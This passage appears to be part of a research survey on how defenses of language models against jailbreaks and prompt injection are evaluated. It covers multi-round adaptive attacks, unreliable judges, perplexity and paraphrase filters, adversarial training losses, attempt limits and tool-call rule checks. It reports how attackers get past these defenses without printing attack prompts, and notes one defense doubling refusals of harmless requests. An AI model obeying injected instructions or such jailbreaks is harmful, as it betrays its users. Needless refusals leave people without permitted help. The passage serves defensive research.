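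Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much depends on letting the attacker try again. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. They ran 945 contests between three models and scored the same contests in two ways:

| Model under attack | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
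|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain, Hartmann and Li gives an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the last column.) Success was still rising when the contests ended, so more rounds would have produced higher figures.

Extra rounds give an attacker more chances and more to learn from. In a follow-up on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had the same number of attempts but couldn't see this history succeeded in none.

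Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, found that repetition mattered more. Against an undefended Qwen2.5-7B, an attacker who never saw the replies succeeded on 70 of 100 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. Repeated attempts may be enough against a small model like this one, while an attacker may have to study a stronger model first, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle that.

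### Why evaluation is harder than for images

Researchers who test image defenses at least agree on what they are measuring, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that those who test language models often don't.

Attacks on language models have no counterpart to the 8/255 limit. An attacker can usually send any text, and it isn't obvious which successes should count. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, that reveals little. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes limiting how unlikely the text may be, but researchers haven't generally adopted a limit.

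It is also harder to tell whether an attack succeeded. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgment, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. This judge may count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, or the attack may fool it too. A defense that uses the same judge as its filter will always get a perfect score, because it blocks every answer the judge would count as harmful. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of seven models according to one judge and Mistral-7B according to another.

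Even a mechanical check can miscount successful attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark that counts an injection as successful if a particular word appears in the output. When they read 1,024 outputs themselves, they found 67 false alarms, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is in "indicate".

Searching for attacks is difficult because text is discrete. PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but no word lies halfway between two others, so gradients are a poor guide. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimated that the leading automated attack of the time took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness when the search is this inefficient. Chen and colleagues have since rebuilt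 the search program from the twelve-defense study with cheaper models, and a full run of 800 attempts on each of 80 cases now costs less than $200.

Finally, many important models are closed, and their owners change them without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test on the same version.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that jailbreaks may be simpler in principle, because a model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whereas a classifier has to be right about every image. They recommend studying narrow problems with exact definitions. Prompt injection in AgentDojo comes fairly close to this, because an attack succeeds only if the agent calls a specific tool.

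### Filters and paraphrasing as baselines

The work on images had a strong, simple baseline in tuned adversarial training. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues looked for equivalents among the standard defenses. Their first candidate was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds too surprising. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words),

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

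where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10; if every token had a probability of 1/10,000, it is 10,000.

The automated attack produced gibberish prompts, and the perplexity filter caught practically all of them. The filter also rejected 6% to 9% of ordinary requests, depending on the version. When the attack was modified to keep the perplexity of its prompts low as well, it mostly stopped working.

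Their second candidate defense had another model paraphrase each prompt. This cut the attack's success rate on the model Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack added. On Alpaca the rate fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests even with no attack added. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10% to 15%.

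These results depended on attacks that produced gibberish. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones. Zhan and colleagues broke eight defenses, including perplexity filtering and paraphrasing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested input-level defenses against attacks written in ordinary language. The best average improvement was 2.67%, and in 11 of 30 model-defense combinations, the attacks succeeded more often than with no defense.

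Checking the output has held up better when a program can be told exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can't recognize every harmful answer the way it can find a known secret.

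### Adversarial training for language models

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried adversarial training, but generating one strong attack could take hours, so they trained on harmful prompts written by people instead. The automated attack still succeeded about 95% of the time.

To avoid this problem, some researchers perturb the numbers that represent words inside the model, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues report that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rewords a request. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of the language people use, and get better results by generating more varied examples.

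Chen and colleagues' defense against prompt injection is the closest counterpart to PGD adversarial training. Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve broken defenses, was trained on simple, fixed injections. For each training example, Chen and colleagues instead try up to 240 injections against the current version of the model and train on the most effective one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

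They also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign's loss in effect keeps the trained model π close to the undefended model π₀ when both read the injected text:

KL( π(· | injected text) ‖ π₀(· | injected text) ).

This pulls the model back towards one that obeys injections. The new loss compares it with what the undefended model would have done without the injection:

KL( π(· | injected text) ‖ π₀(· | clean text) ).

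TRADES is based on a similar idea, since it penalizes a classifier when its outputs differ between clean and altered images. The table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately, measured on attacks that the training didn't include.

| Model and test attack | Weak training attacks, old loss | Strong training attacks, old loss | Strong training attacks, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
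| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reinforcement learning | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

In three of the four rows, most of the improvement came from stronger training attacks. The middle column comes closest to a plain adversarial-training baseline. Comparing the new loss only with Meta-SecAlign would have made the loss appear responsible for the whole gain.

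The new loss still looks valuable, but the baseline may not be optimally tuned. Both losses have a setting, β, that controls how strongly training keeps the model near its reference. Lowering β for the old loss would weaken the pull towards the insecure reference model and might close part of the gap. Chen and colleagues say that adaptive tests take too many resources for them to study such settings systematically.

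The Qwen model also complicates a conclusion from the twelve-defense study. Nasr and colleagues had argued, from experience with images, that training gives meaningful robustness only when it generates attacks against the model as it learns. Qwen was trained on a saved set of attacks made against Llama. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per case, the attack success rate was 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign's method on the same model. Qwen also completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Strong attacks can therefore be useful for training even when they were made against a different model. Human attackers might well raise the 8.8%, and Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved.

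Comparisons with equal tuning remain uncommon. *TERM* (2026) reports better protection and fewer needless refusals than seven other defenses under one evaluation protocol, but a shared protocol doesn't ensure that each defense has its best settings. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a competing defense more carefully. It used 5 altered copies of each prompt instead of the recommended 10, then repeated the test with 10 to check that the smaller number hadn't weakened the defense. Rankings are hard to trust without a well-tuned baseline. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also notes that comparative studies keep finding no defense that is best everywhere.

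### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

Defenders object that these tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change to the input, and called robustness to white-box attacks too high a bar for most purposes. Lakera, which sells protection for language models, argues that several layers of defense make attacks much harder and that blocking suspicious users early denies them unlimited attempts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes its adaptive tests as harder than those in the original papers, not as a correction of those papers.

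Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. Cryptography also relies on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking it would take more than any existing technology can provide. A defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors doesn't offer comparable protection.

Partial defenses help against an attacker with few attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues combined warnings in the prompt with a check on the response. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered attack success from 34.0% to 9.7% on fixed prompts and from 74.3% to 45.0% when the attacker had ten attempts. The defense prevented 71% of successful attacks on fixed prompts but only 39% with ten attempts, although the reduction in percentage points was slightly larger with ten attempts (29 versus 24). It also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless but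 suspicious-looking requests from 9.6% to 19.6%.

Attackers also succeed more often against leading models when they get more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some cases evidently take far more attempts to break than others, so a limit on attempts would offer real protection.

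Such a limit is hard to enforce against prompt injection, because the attacker isn't the user. Someone can email the same injection to thousands of people's agents, and blocking those people would punish the victims. An attacker could also develop an attack on their own account and then use it on a stranger's agent that runs the same model, where it might work on the first try. When Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed input sequences that had worked once, the sequences worked again 67% of the time on the same model, but only 12% of the time on other models.

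Stronger defenses make attacks considerably more expensive. Chen and colleagues report that the average successful attack on their Qwen model took 227 queries, up from 109, and cost $34.90, up from $5.92. These averages leave out failed searches. If each failure uses all 800 attempts, the stronger defenses raise the attacker's total from roughly 300 queries per success to about 8,600. That increase would deter someone who wants a chatbot to say something rude, but probably not someone who expects to steal a company's data.

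Another approach is to restrict what the model can do even when it is fooled. Progent, for example, checks each of an agent's tool calls against fixed rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues found that it lowered attack success on a small Qwen model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defense succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used a single hand-written attack template and describe the result as one small data point. Researchers have so far tested most defenses of this kind mainly against fixed lists of attacks, the same sort of test that the twelve broken defenses had passed.
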